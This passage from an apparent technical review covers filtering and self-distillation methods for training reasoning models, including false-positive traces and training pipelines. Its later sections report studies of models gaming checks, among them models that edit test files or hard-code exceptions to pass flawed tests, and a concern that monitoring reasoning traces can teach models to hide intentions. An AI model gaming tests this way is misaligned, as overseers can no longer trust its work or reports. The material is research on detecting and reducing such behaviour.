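| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO had learned to solve its training problems without getting better at programming in general. The training set had only about 65 problems, and a larger one might reduce the overfitting, but GRPO improved on new problems under the same conditions. On the science and tool-use tasks, SDPO did generalise to new questions of the same kind, averaging 66.1% against GRPO's 67.0%. However, training with SDPO on any one science lowered accuracy on the other four tasks by 7 to 17 points on average, whereas training with GRPO raised it slightly.

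Adhinarta and colleagues also tested whether OPSD's teacher uses the reference solution. In OPSD, the teacher not only has the solution but also has Qwen3's thinking mode switched on, while the student has it switched off. The researchers varied both features and tested the trained students with thinking mode off. The untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 19.3% on the three competitions.

| Solution in the teacher's prompt | Teacher with thinking | Teacher without thinking |
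|---|---|---|
| Correct solution to this problem | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| None | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| Solution to another problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |

Providing the correct solution helped no more than providing an irrelevant one, and providing no solution worked best. The student had learned to reason at length, as the model already does in thinking mode.

Zhao and colleagues' measurements suggest one reason. In the pens example, the teacher and the student disagreed most about the wrong step. With Qwen3-8B, the average divergence was 0.79 on words of style and reasoning such as "wait" and "maybe", and only 0.06 on mathematical terms. Zhao and colleagues therefore cap each token's contribution to the loss. This made training more stable, but differences in style still provide no information about the mathematics.

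OPSD's updates also looked unhelpful. Adhinarta and colleagues compared the direction of each method's updates with the direction that raises the reward on new problems, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). For Qwen3-8B in mathematics, the similarity was +0.12 for GRPO and about −0.16 for OPSD. OPSD's updates were far more consistent from run to run than GRPO's, so the token scores did reduce noise, but the updates didn't point towards better performance.

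### Why self-distillation favours the dominant solution

Training can narrow onto one method for reasons that apply to many algorithms, but self-distillation adds another. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, study the case where the teacher's prompt contains a randomly chosen correct solution d. With a fixed teacher and a penalty of strength β for leaving the starting policy π₀, they prove that the best policy is proportional to

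π₀(y | x) exp(E[log (π₀(y | x, d)/π₀(y | x))]/(1 + β))

where E is the average over demonstrations. The reward doesn't appear in this formula. Instead, a solution gains probability if seeing the demonstrations makes the model more likely to write it. Under reinforcement learning with the same kind of penalty, the best policy preserves the ratios between correct solutions.

In the earlier example with methods A and B, A is five times as likely as B, so five in six successes use A. If a demonstration of A multiplies the ratio of A to B by four and a demonstration of B divides it by four, then with β = 0 the ratio grows by a factor of 4^(5/6 − 1/6), or about 2.5, from 5 to 12.6. If the updated model then supplies both the teacher and the demonstrations, the next round raises the ratio to about 41, whereas exact filtering would have left it at 5.

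Nicolicioiu and colleagues illustrate this with 100 possible actions divided into four blocks, where actions in two of the blocks earn a reward. GRPO with a penalty of any strength kept both rewarded blocks, while self-distillation always collapsed onto the one that was initially slightly more likely. They built the teacher by raising the probabilities of actions near the demonstrated one, so the example shows the effect of this bias but not whether language models have it.

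They then trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs whose branches consist of, for example, birds or fruits. The model trained by self-distillation used the fewest kinds of branch and failed on harder graphs that required the less obvious routes. Even varied demonstrations from outside models didn't help. In the calculation above, showing A and B equally often would have preserved the ratio, so the teacher must favour some solutions regardless of the demonstration it sees.

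The results on science questions are the source of a figure that Robert and Qader quote. They write that self-distillation raised pass@1 on Qwen3-8B from 71.9% to 73.4% while pass@16 fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. In the original paper, the first number in each pair belongs to a model trained with GRPO, not to the model before self-distillation. The second belongs to a variant that averages the losses from up to three teachers, each with a different demonstration:

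| Average of four sciences | GRPO | One demonstration | Three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, k = 1 | 71.9% | 72.7% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, k = 16 | 83.6% | 78.7% | 78.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, k = 1 | 62.0% | 69.1% | 68.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, k = 16 | 84.0% | 75.5% | 75.3% |

The table shows that self-distillation ended with a lower pass@16 than GRPO, but it can't show whether pass@16 fell during training. Pass@16 is also a poor measure of variety on questions with four options, since 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time. The graph experiment is better evidence of variety because it counts different routes.

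### Changing what the teacher sees

Robert and Qader argue that giving the teacher extra information helps only if the student could work out that information at test time. A teacher with the answer in its prompt rarely needs words of hesitation, so the student learns to stop using them, even though it still needs to check its work and change course. In one study they review, a critic model copied the correct steps of each attempt and rewrote only the wrong ones. Students whose teacher was shown this corrected version scored 5.3 points higher than students whose teacher was shown the reference solution. Robert and Qader also recommend varied demonstrations, but these had failed in the graph experiment.

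Another approach changes the loss. The version given earlier, KL(π ‖ T), penalises a student only lightly for ignoring some of the teacher's options. If the teacher divides its probability equally between A and B, a student that chooses A 99% of the time has a loss of only 0.64. KL(T ‖ π) gives 1.61, and it grows without limit as the student's probability of choosing B approaches zero. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues add KL(T ‖ π) to the loss where the teacher is uncertain. The added term can keep B among the student's options only if the teacher still gives B some probability.

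### Reversing the signal on correct attempts

Kim and colleagues argue that a correct attempt needs no correction, so pulling it towards the teacher only discourages the student's own way of solving the problem. Their method, RLRT (RLVR with Reversed Teacher), gives extra weight to the tokens in correct attempts that the teacher considered unlikely. For a correct attempt with GRPO advantage A, each token gets

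A × [(1 − λ) + λ clip(π(yₜ)/T(yₜ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε)]

Failed attempts keep their ordinary GRPO advantage. Suppose the demonstration uses method A. The teacher gives A's first token a probability of 0.8 and the first token of method B a probability of 0.05, while the student gives them 0.5 and 0.1. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1, B's first token gets 1.5 times the usual advantage and A's gets 0.81 times.

RLSD, an earlier method, uses the opposite ratio and so favours the tokens that the teacher prefers in correct attempts. Kim and colleagues trained both on mathematics problems:

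| Average of six mathematics benchmarks | Untrained | GRPO | RLSD | RLRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, k = 1 | 22.8% | 31.7% | 28.8% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, k = 16 | 47.7% | 53.2% | 50.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, k = 1 | 38.6% | 70.4% | 67.8% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, k = 16 | 63.5% | 86.9% | 83.3% | 89.1% |

SDPO collapsed early on the base models and brought Qwen3-8B to only 39.5% at k = 1. A method that used self-distillation only for failed attempts and GRPO for successful ones didn't solve the problem, scoring 27.9%.

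Kim and colleagues tested whether disagreement with the teacher marks important decisions by interrupting attempts with "Wait, let me reconsider." and letting the model continue. Before training, interrupting at the point of greatest disagreement corrected wrong attempts about twice as often as interrupting at a random point. This supports their account, although an unlikely token in a correct attempt can also be a pointless but harmless detour. When they also applied the reversed weights to failed attempts, responses kept getting longer and training collapsed after about 40 steps.

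The experiments cover only mathematics and Qwen3 models, and Robert and Qader warn that even random rewards can raise scores on Qwen models. RLRT also loses the original appeal of self-distillation, because it treats all tokens of a failed attempt alike and, as with GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails.

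## Correct answers reached by faulty reasoning

A false positive is a trace that passes the checker even though its reasoning is wrong, is irrelevant to the answer, or exploits a flaw in the test. One example is attempt 3 at the pens problem, which gets 15 by adding 6 and 9.

Some faults do more harm than others. In an example from *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), a model works out how long a reader who went from page 60 to page 90 in the past hour will need for the last 120 pages of a book. The model calculates 60 − 90 = −30 pages, drops the minus sign and correctly answers 4 hours. Its method would work for other books. Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 also gives the correct value, 1/4, but crossing out matching digits fails for nearly every other fraction.

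The fraction is an example of "numerical coincidence", one of six kinds of false positive that *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found in the answers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The most common kind, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero. Another 21 cases were "Miracle Steps", where the right result appears after working that doesn't lead to it.

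Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many of these answers. When they made it answer without reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other false positives. The difference fits their explanation, although 64 candidates is a lot, and a model could also narrow down an answer it had never seen.

### How guesses fill the training set

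Suppose that every question has five options, and that a model knows the answer to a share s of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. It answers s + (1 − s)/5 of them correctly, so the share of guesses among the kept traces is

(1 − s)/(1 + 4s)

A model that knows one answer in ten therefore fills nearly two thirds of its training set with guesses:

| Questions the model knows | Guesses kept, one attempt | Guesses kept, eight attempts, one success per question | Guesses kept, one attempt, 1,000 possible answers |
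|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 88% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 44% | 77% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 17% | 45% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 5% | 17% | 0.02% |

The third column shows a drawback of giving every solved problem equal weight. Eight random guesses at a five-choice question include the right answer 83% of the time, so questions the model doesn't understand enter the training set almost as often as questions it does understand.

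Before training, GPT-J answered 36.6% of CommonsenseQA correctly when it reasoned in writing. If it picked an option at random whenever it didn't know the answer, about 43% of its correct answers were guesses. Zelikman and colleagues point out that simple cues, such as which option is closest in meaning to the question, give about 30% accuracy. If its guesses were right that often, they made up about three quarters of its correct answers. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a paper on a medical reasoning model, describes the same problem with multiple-choice exams, where a model can choose the right option through an illogical or factually wrong argument.

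Filtering can still improve the reasoning, because a sound method reaches the correct answer more often than a guess does. If the sound method always succeeds and a guess succeeds one time in five, a round of exact filtering multiplies the ratio of sound solutions to guesses by five. Consistent with this, when people compared explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR, they were 30% more likely to rank the later explanation higher.

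### More random sampling and worse traces

The number of false positives also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model chooses less likely tokens. STaR uses greedy decoding, which corresponds to temperature 0. When Zelikman and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.5 or 0.7, right answers with wrong reasoning became much more common, and the resulting models were worse than those from STaR without hints. In arithmetic, the written working gradually became nonsensical and the model stopped improving.

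In the pens problem, for example, attempts 1 and 3 have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 at temperature 1, so one in five attempts with the correct answer is a false positive. If temperature T acted on whole attempts, the ratio of these probabilities would change from 4 to 4^(1/T), and the share of false positives would be 6% at a temperature of 0.5 and 33% at 2. Real sampling applies the temperature to each token, so a long trace has many chances to go wrong. The calculation also assumes that the sound trace is the more probable one.

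Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, measured the effect of false positives directly. A version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters wrote solutions to multiple-choice questions about dates, and the researchers read the 170 that had correct answers. They found wrong reasoning in 28% of them. They then trained smaller versions of GPT-3 on all 170 solutions, on the 123 sound ones, or on a random 123 of the 170:

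| Student model | All 170 | 123 sound | Random 123 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion parameters | 17.1% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 38.7% | 28.8% | 18.9% |
| 6.7 billion parameters | 60.4% | 55.0% | 50.5% |

Ho and colleagues write that training on the hand-picked solutions gave 5–8% better results at equal dataset size, although their table shows gaps of 0, 9.9 and 4.5 points. The test had only 111 questions, so 4.5 points is five questions. For every student model, training on all 170 solutions worked at least as well as training on only the sound ones. Removing bad traces can therefore do more harm than good if nothing replaces them.

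### False positives in newer models

Better models haven't eliminated the problem. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B to check the reasoning behind correct answers to DAPO-Math problems from three models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Qwen3-32B judged the reasoning flawed in 20–40% of cases. Flaws were most common on problems that a model rarely solved, so methods that give these problems extra weight probably also increase the share of false positives.

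Mang and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 problems that their smaller model had answered correctly only through faulty reasoning. The reasoning was faulty in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. Strong models therefore make such errors too, but these rates don't indicate how often they do so on ordinary problems, because Mang and colleagues chose the set to provoke the errors.

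Most recent measurements use a language model to judge the reasoning. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) used two such judges to grade 239 correct attempts. They agreed on 228, but two models can miss the same errors. Ding and colleagues found that many judges were too strict, marking solutions as flawed for trivial reasons such as an unsimplified fraction.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that developers can't tell which accepted responses are wrong even from a complete record of the prompts, responses, checker labels and gradients. The same labels and training run are consistent with different assumptions about which responses are correct. Developers therefore need information from outside the checker to find these false positives.

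### Scoring each step

A step-level reward model, also called a process reward model, scores each step of a trace instead of only the final answer. Its training labels can come from people, which is expensive, or from sampled continuations, as in Setlur and colleagues' method. Sampled labels rate the step of adding 6 and 9 highly because it leads to an accepted answer, so a reward model trained on them would fail to catch the false positive.

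Sampling also gives noisy labels. To detect a difference d between two success rates near p, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of success, one needs about

15.7 p(1 − p)/d²

continuations from each point. In one trace examined by Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, the average step lowered the success rate by about 0.05. For a success rate near one half, detecting such a change takes nearly 1,600 continuations before the step and as many after it. With 16, a more practical number, the researchers could reliably detect only 2.3–24% of the changes between neighbouring steps, depending on the model and the problems.

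Larger falls over several steps were easier to detect. Xiong, Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small add-on to reject the step at which the success rate had clearly fallen too far below its starting value. The model then samples a replacement for that step. They compared this with choosing among eight complete solutions:

| Average of five mathematics benchmarks | One attempt | Best of eight by step scores | Majority vote of eight | Rejecting bad steps |
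|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 54.6% | 62.4% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 24.2% | 30.2% | 30.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 58.1% | 70.6% | 66.8% |

An existing step-level reward model hardly helped to choose among eight attempts, which together took seven to eight times as many tokens as one. Rejecting bad steps took only 21–40% more tokens than a single attempt. However, the labels for the rejection method also depend on final answers, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that the accepted reasoning is valid.

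Step scores can also create new ways to exploit the reward. Ding and colleagues rewarded a model for the proportion of its steps that came before the first error. The model learned to write only high-confidence steps and skip uncertain ones. Its accuracy at first rose faster than with the ordinary reward but then stalled, and its reasoning had more gaps.

Step-level rewards can work well if they are exact. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used an artificial task in which a program could score every explanation exactly. Reinforcement learning with this score raised the average score on new cases from 0.731 to 0.871. When a weaker checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. When only the final outcome earned a reward, 137 of 150 training steps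 provided no learning signal.

### Grading the whole trace

A critic is a language model that reads a complete trace and looks for errors. Unlike labels from sampled continuations, its verdict can depend on whether a step, such as adding 6 and 9, makes sense. Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a critic on attempts that reached correct answers but in which Qwen3-32B had marked the first error.

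A critic can itself produce false positives by correctly guessing that a trace is flawed without finding the flaw. Ding and colleagues therefore made it name the faulty step. The critic received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. When it correctly judged a trace to be flawed, its reward was reduced by the distance between the step it named and the actual faulty step, divided by the number of steps. For example, if the error is in step 4 of 10 and the critic names step 7, its reward is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

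In the main training run, a sound solution earned 1, a false positive 0 and a wrong answer −1. Because GRPO subtracts the group's average, this rule encourages false positives while wrong answers outnumber sound ones and penalises them later:

| Group of eight attempts | Advantage if sound | Advantage if false positive | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 1 false positive, 6 wrong | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
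| 5 sound, 1 false positive, 2 wrong | +0.73 | −0.44 | −1.60 |

Ding and colleagues chose this design because penalising false positives from the start had slowed early learning, though it eventually led to better results. Flawed reasoning may at first be the model's only way to reach a right answer. With the new rewards, the model produced fewer false positives and did better on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond than with ordinary rewards. Training took less than 20% longer. The researchers used Qwen3-32B both to provide the critic's labels and to measure the decline in false positives, which could exaggerate the decline, but a manual check also found an improvement.

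Mang and colleagues gave their critic a separate rubric for each problem, so that it could check for the steps a valid solution needs. Reinforcement learning with the critic's scores as rewards led to 71% fewer Miracle Steps than rewarding final answers. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The method requires a rubric for every training problem and a critic call for every attempt. A critic can also miss a subtle error or reward an argument that only looks rigorous.

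### Formal proofs

Formal proof checkers such as Lean verify that each inference follows from the axioms and earlier results, without relying on a model's judgement. Barring a very unlikely bug in the checker, an accepted proof is valid and can't contain a lucky guess or a missing step. Polu and colleagues could therefore train on every proof that Lean accepted without worrying about false positives of the kind in STaR.

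The guarantee covers only the statement written in Lean. If a translator turned the pens problem into "6 + 9 = 15", the checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Such mistakes can be hard to notice. In Lean, for example, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 9 − 24 = 0 is a theorem, and a careless translation could be much easier to prove than the original problem.

The method also takes more preparation than comparing final answers. Zelikman and colleagues note that Polu and colleagues needed problems written in Lean, many samples per problem, a separately trained model to guide the search, and a starting model already fine-tuned on mathematics. Many everyday questions, such as where to put grapes before paying for them, have no natural formal version.

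### Why removing bad outputs can leave the tendency

Even a checker that judges every output correctly may not prevent bad behaviour. In August 2025, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout reported in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* that training only on honest solutions could make a model cheat more.

They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems together with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case as a special exception, which counted as cheating. The experiment had three steps:

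1. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this meant writing special exceptions. It cheated in 28% of its responses.
2. The researchers sampled ten responses per problem, selected ones that didn't cheat and removed any remaining cheats. A language model judged the responses, and the researchers also checked them by hand, which caught two or three cheats that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
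3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples without the system prompt.

The trained model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the system prompt in the training examples, cheating fell.

They attribute the increase to the reasoning in the honest examples. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified one as wrong in 20%. In one example, a test wrongly gave the minimum of 10, 20 and 0 as 20. The model noticed the error, considered adding an exception to get around it, and then wrote a correct program. Fine-tuning on this response makes the model more likely to write the correct program, but also more likely to consider an exception.

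A calculation with invented numbers shows how the second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose the system prompt makes the model consider cheating in half of its responses, and the model cheats in 56% of those, which gives the observed rate of 28%. Filtering then leaves 72 honest traces out of every 100, and 22 of those 72, or 31%, consider cheating. Suppose also that without the prompt, the model considers cheating in only 5% of its responses, and so cheats in 2.8%. If imitation raises the 5% to 31% and lowers the 56% to 30%, the cheating rate without the prompt rises from 2.8% to about 9%.

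By the same reasoning, a model that already thinks about cheating most of the time should improve, because thoughts of cheating appear less often in the training examples. The results fit this. When the researchers trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest responses, GPT-4o cheated more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had high rates to begin with, cheated less. For every model, removing the system prompt from the training examples led to more cheating than keeping it.

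The transfer to other models is also evidence against a purely hidden signal in the text, since the researchers would expect such a signal to affect only the model that wrote the text. But they didn't test their explanation more directly by training on the programs without the traces. They confirmed the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think it is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

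*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* proposes reinforcing the right reasons as well as the right outcomes. For instance, a developer could also discard programs that don't cheat but whose reasoning traces include plans to pass the tests at any cost. The discussion below the paper raises the objection that many safety researchers avoid training against a monitor that reads the traces, because the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them. Keeping the original prompt in the training data is simpler and reduced cheating in the experiment.

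STaR's rationalisation also removes a hint from the prompt before training. Even if every kept trace were valid, the model might learn to settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards.

### Reinforcement learning with the same checker

Reinforcement learning doesn't remove false positives by itself, because GRPO gives them the same advantage as sound solutions. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards for correct final answers and found that, throughout training, about 30% of its attempts with correct answers had flawed reasoning, even as its accuracy rose.

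Repeated training strengthens a faulty method if the checker accepts it more often than sound ones. Guessing becomes rarer because it usually fails, but a faulty method that reliably passes the checker becomes more common. Suppose that 1.2% of attempts involve cheating and always pass, while honest attempts pass half the time. If each round of training exactly reproduces the distribution of accepted attempts, the odds of cheating double every round, and after ten rounds 93% of attempts involve cheating. Policy-gradient training favours cheating for the same reason.

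In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models had to solve Countdown puzzles by editing a program, but they could also edit the file that tested it. A teacher model, o4-mini, sometimes changed the test when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept every trace that passed, and 1.2% of these were cheats.

After fine-tuning on this data, the student models almost never cheated. GRPO with the same test then made most of the larger models cheat within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of problems. Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The filter had let in the bad examples, but cheating became common only during reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues didn't test repeated rounds of filtering, which could have had the same effect.

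Reinforcement learning can also improve reasoning when shortcuts fail often enough. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), it substantially reduced errors in deriving probabilities. But models with 3 billion parameters often learned to skip the calculation and predict the answer, much as the Qwen3 model learned to guess when trained only on successes.

If a second monitor can detect cheating, reinforcement learning can penalise the flagged attempts as well as discard them, whereas a filter can only discard them. *Steering RL Training* compared ways to prevent cheating on programming tasks and found that penalising flagged attempts worked better than discarding them, but did more damage to the model's programming ability when the monitor was inaccurate.

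## Where filtering remains in use

Developers of large reasoning models now seldom rely on filtered behaviour cloning alone, but many still use it as one stage of training. It can prepare a model for reinforcement learning, transfer what a model learned through reinforcement learning to a fresh copy of that model, or transfer a stronger model's skills to a smaller one. Its weaknesses matter less when the next stage can correct them.

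### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known sequence comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which Lambert counts among the canonical training recipes. DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The result, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To build R1, DeepSeek returned to the pretrained model and trained it in four stages:

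1. **Readable traces.** R1-Zero wrote several attempts at each of a few thousand problems. DeepSeek kept those with correct answers and a readable format, had them rewritten in a conversational style, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the results.
2. **First reinforcement learning.** GRPO rewarded correct answers and added a bonus for staying in one language.
3. **Filtered attempts.** The model from the previous stage made several attempts at each problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. Fixed rules checked some answers, and DeepSeek-V3 compared others with a reference answer. A further filter removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added 200,000 on writing, factual questions, software engineering and other subjects. It then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the whole set.
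4. **Second reinforcement learning.** Another 1,700 steps combined the rules for reasoning tasks with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The version published in *Nature*, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), gives scores after each stage:

| Benchmark | Readable traces | First reinforcement learning | Filtered attempts | Second reinforcement learning |
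|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 6.7% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 85.7% | 91.9% | 86.4% | 91.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 17.8% | 28.2% | 24.9% | 30.1% |

The filtered attempts preserved the gains in mathematics and programming even though training started over. They probably added little, since a four-point gain on AIME amounts to about one problem. Guo and colleagues attribute the large gain in code editing to the added software engineering and non-reasoning data, so it can't be credited to filtering.

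Scores on C-Eval and SimpleQA fell after fine-tuning on filtered attempts and recovered with reinforcement learning. Rewards can hardly teach a model facts it has never seen, so the fine-tuned model probably still had the knowledge but used it less well. Discarding failed attempts also did little harm at this point, because the model that generated them had already been trained with GRPO, which penalised many failures. Reasoning traces with errors but correct final answers can still pass every stage, because the rules check only the final answer.

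### Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0

Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model that interprets images for robots, follows a similar sequence with a stricter filter. After supervised training and a first round of GRPO, the model made four attempts at each query from a large collection that had answers but no written reasoning. The researchers then applied three checks:

- The answer had to reach a minimum score under the rewards used for GRPO. Some tasks give partial credit, such as pointing at an object, where a closer point earns more.
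- A language model rejected traces that were incoherent or repetitive, or whose steps didn't follow from the image.
- The researchers favoured queries on which the attempts agreed, because agreement makes a lucky guess less likely.

If the last check required complete agreement, it would remove nearly all random guesses. Four guesses at a question with five options are all correct only 0.16% of the time. But a problem the model solves half the time would pass only 6% of the time, compared with 66% for one it solves nine times in ten. The check therefore favours easy problems, and it doesn't detect a faulty shortcut that the model takes every time.

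About a million traces remained. The researchers retrained the clean pretrained checkpoint on these traces and the remaining direct answers. They then used GRPO to train two specialists from the retrained model, one on tasks with partial credit and one on tasks with right-or-wrong answers, and combined the two specialists' weights.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* gives two main reasons for the filtered stage: reinforcement learning is an expensive way to produce reasoning at scale, and its attempts mix sound and spurious reasoning. Tencent restarted from the clean checkpoint because the policy at the end of reinforcement learning covers only a narrow range of behaviour. But that policy also wrote the new traces, so restarting can't remove all of the narrowness. The broad collection of queries and the direct answers may help more. The second round of GRPO can correct errors that lower the reward, but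 it is unlikely to recover a solution method that has disappeared from the model's attempts.

### Combining specialists

Filtering can also merge several models into one. In *MintAct*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained Apple models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to operate phones, desktop computers and websites and to use visual tools. They first used reinforcement learning to train a specialist for each domain. They then applied rejection sampling to the specialists' runs (a run is all the actions an agent takes on a task) and fine-tuned a single model on the runs they kept. Finally, they trained this model with reinforcement learning on all the domains together, which gave it a chance to correct mistakes that did not appear in any specialist's successful runs.

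*K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes a different order of training. For the largest model, with 375 billion parameters, the developers trained five specialists with reinforcement learning and merged their weights directly, which took a few minutes. They then used supervised fine-tuning to address the remaining gaps, mainly with runs generated by two outside models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. For the first 280 billion tokens, they used all the runs, including failed ones. For the last 50 billion, they repeated only the correct runs while gradually lowering the learning rate.

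This schedule trains on the failures first, as general practice, and then on the successes. The order fits the results of Step Rejection Fine-Tuning, where a model learned a great deal from failures alone, but mixing them with successes without masking lowered the score. This model had no reinforcement learning afterwards, so nothing later in training could correct faults it learned from the accepted runs.

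The smallest K2 model, with 0.9 billion parameters, learned from several specialists by on-policy distillation instead. On-policy distillation has its own problem with tasks outside the training data. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distilled mathematical specialists into Qwen3-8B. The students reached 97% of their teachers' average score on easier benchmarks, but on harder competition problems they scored 8.6 points lower than the model they had started from. The specialists had lost 11.4 points. Some of that loss comes from how Wang and colleagues grouped the benchmarks, which was by how well the specialists had kept their original scores. But students also lost 3.0 points when they learned from Qwen3-32B, which was generally better than they were at the harder problems. The study compares distillation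 with reinforcement learning and not with filtered imitation, so it doesn't show which is the best way to merge specialists.

### A starting point for reinforcement learning

An agent can't earn a reward if its tool calls are invalid. *ActICL* (2026), a paper on agents that gather their own examples before answering, therefore starts training with filtered imitation. Each model contributes about 4,000 runs, all with valid tool calls and fully correct answers. The loss covers only the text the model wrote, not the tools' output.

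Reinforcement learning can sometimes teach the format by itself. At the start of training, one K2 specialist made at least one invalid tool call in 32.2% of its runs. The rate fell to 0.1%, with nearly all of the drop in the first 30 steps. Filtering is therefore more useful when the starting model almost never completes a run correctly, or when each run takes a lot of compute.

Which runs the filter keeps also affects what reinforcement learning can explore. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) keeps runs that pass verification and follow the required protocol, then rebalances them for variety. The stated aim is to raise entropy before 200 steps of GRPO, so this stage addresses narrowing before reinforcement learning begins.

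*EmbodiedMind* (2026), which trains models for robots, excludes problems that the model fails on every attempt and limits the number it always solves. The paper says this lowers cost and helps prevent the range of outputs from collapsing early. Reinforcement learning can return to the excluded problems once the model has improved. During one K2 specialist's reinforcement learning, the share of prompts with no success in 32 attempts fell from 9.3% to 1.9%, though that specialist hadn't been through a filtered stage first.

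*Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions about the weather, uses a detailed set of filtering rules. A run must earn full credit and include a call to the tool that the question requires, so a correct guess made without the data doesn't count. The filter keeps at most two runs per question and prefers those with fewer errors, fewer turns and shorter responses, in that order. A run in which the model repairs its own faulty code is eligible but ranks below a run without errors, so examples of recovery survive mainly on questions with few clean runs. Reinforcement learning can partly make up for the shortage of these examples, because the model encounters its own errors again during training and earns a reward when it recovers.

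Some tasks, such as product recommendation, have no simple test of whether a trace is good. In *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2027) score a trace by how much it raises the log-probability of the item the customer chose next. If the trace raises this probability from 2% to 6%, its score is log 3, or about 1.1. They keep the best of several traces if its score is positive, and train on it before reinforcement learning. In their ablations, the gains came mainly from ranking the traces, and less from rejecting those that lower the probability.

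### Agents that learn from stronger models

Developers often train smaller agents to imitate a larger model's successful runs. For *Marathoner* (2026), Kimi K3 worked on 53,000 tasks in three agent programs, Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. The researchers kept 40,820 runs that had earned the task's reward and used them to fine-tune Qwen3.5-9B. If Kimi K3 tried each task once in each program, about three quarters of its runs went unused.

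A successful run can still contain mistakes and recoveries. *EHR-Complex* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search medical records, provides 6,000 runs by Kimi-K2.5 whose final answers exactly match the verified ones. The runs average 20.9 messages and include failed queries, database error messages and revised queries. Training on these runs therefore gives the student examples of recovery, but only from the teacher's mistakes.

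*WEFT* (2026) reduces the waste by filtering parts of a run. The teacher completes a series of tasks in order, and a checker tests each one. After a failure, the system restores the earlier state and repeats only the failed task. Suppose a run has five tasks and the teacher completes each with probability 0.7. Sampling whole runs, and stopping each at its first failure, takes about 16.5 task attempts per successful run. With no limit on retries, repeating only the failed tasks takes about 7. The drawback is that the stored run contains no examples of how to continue after a task has failed.

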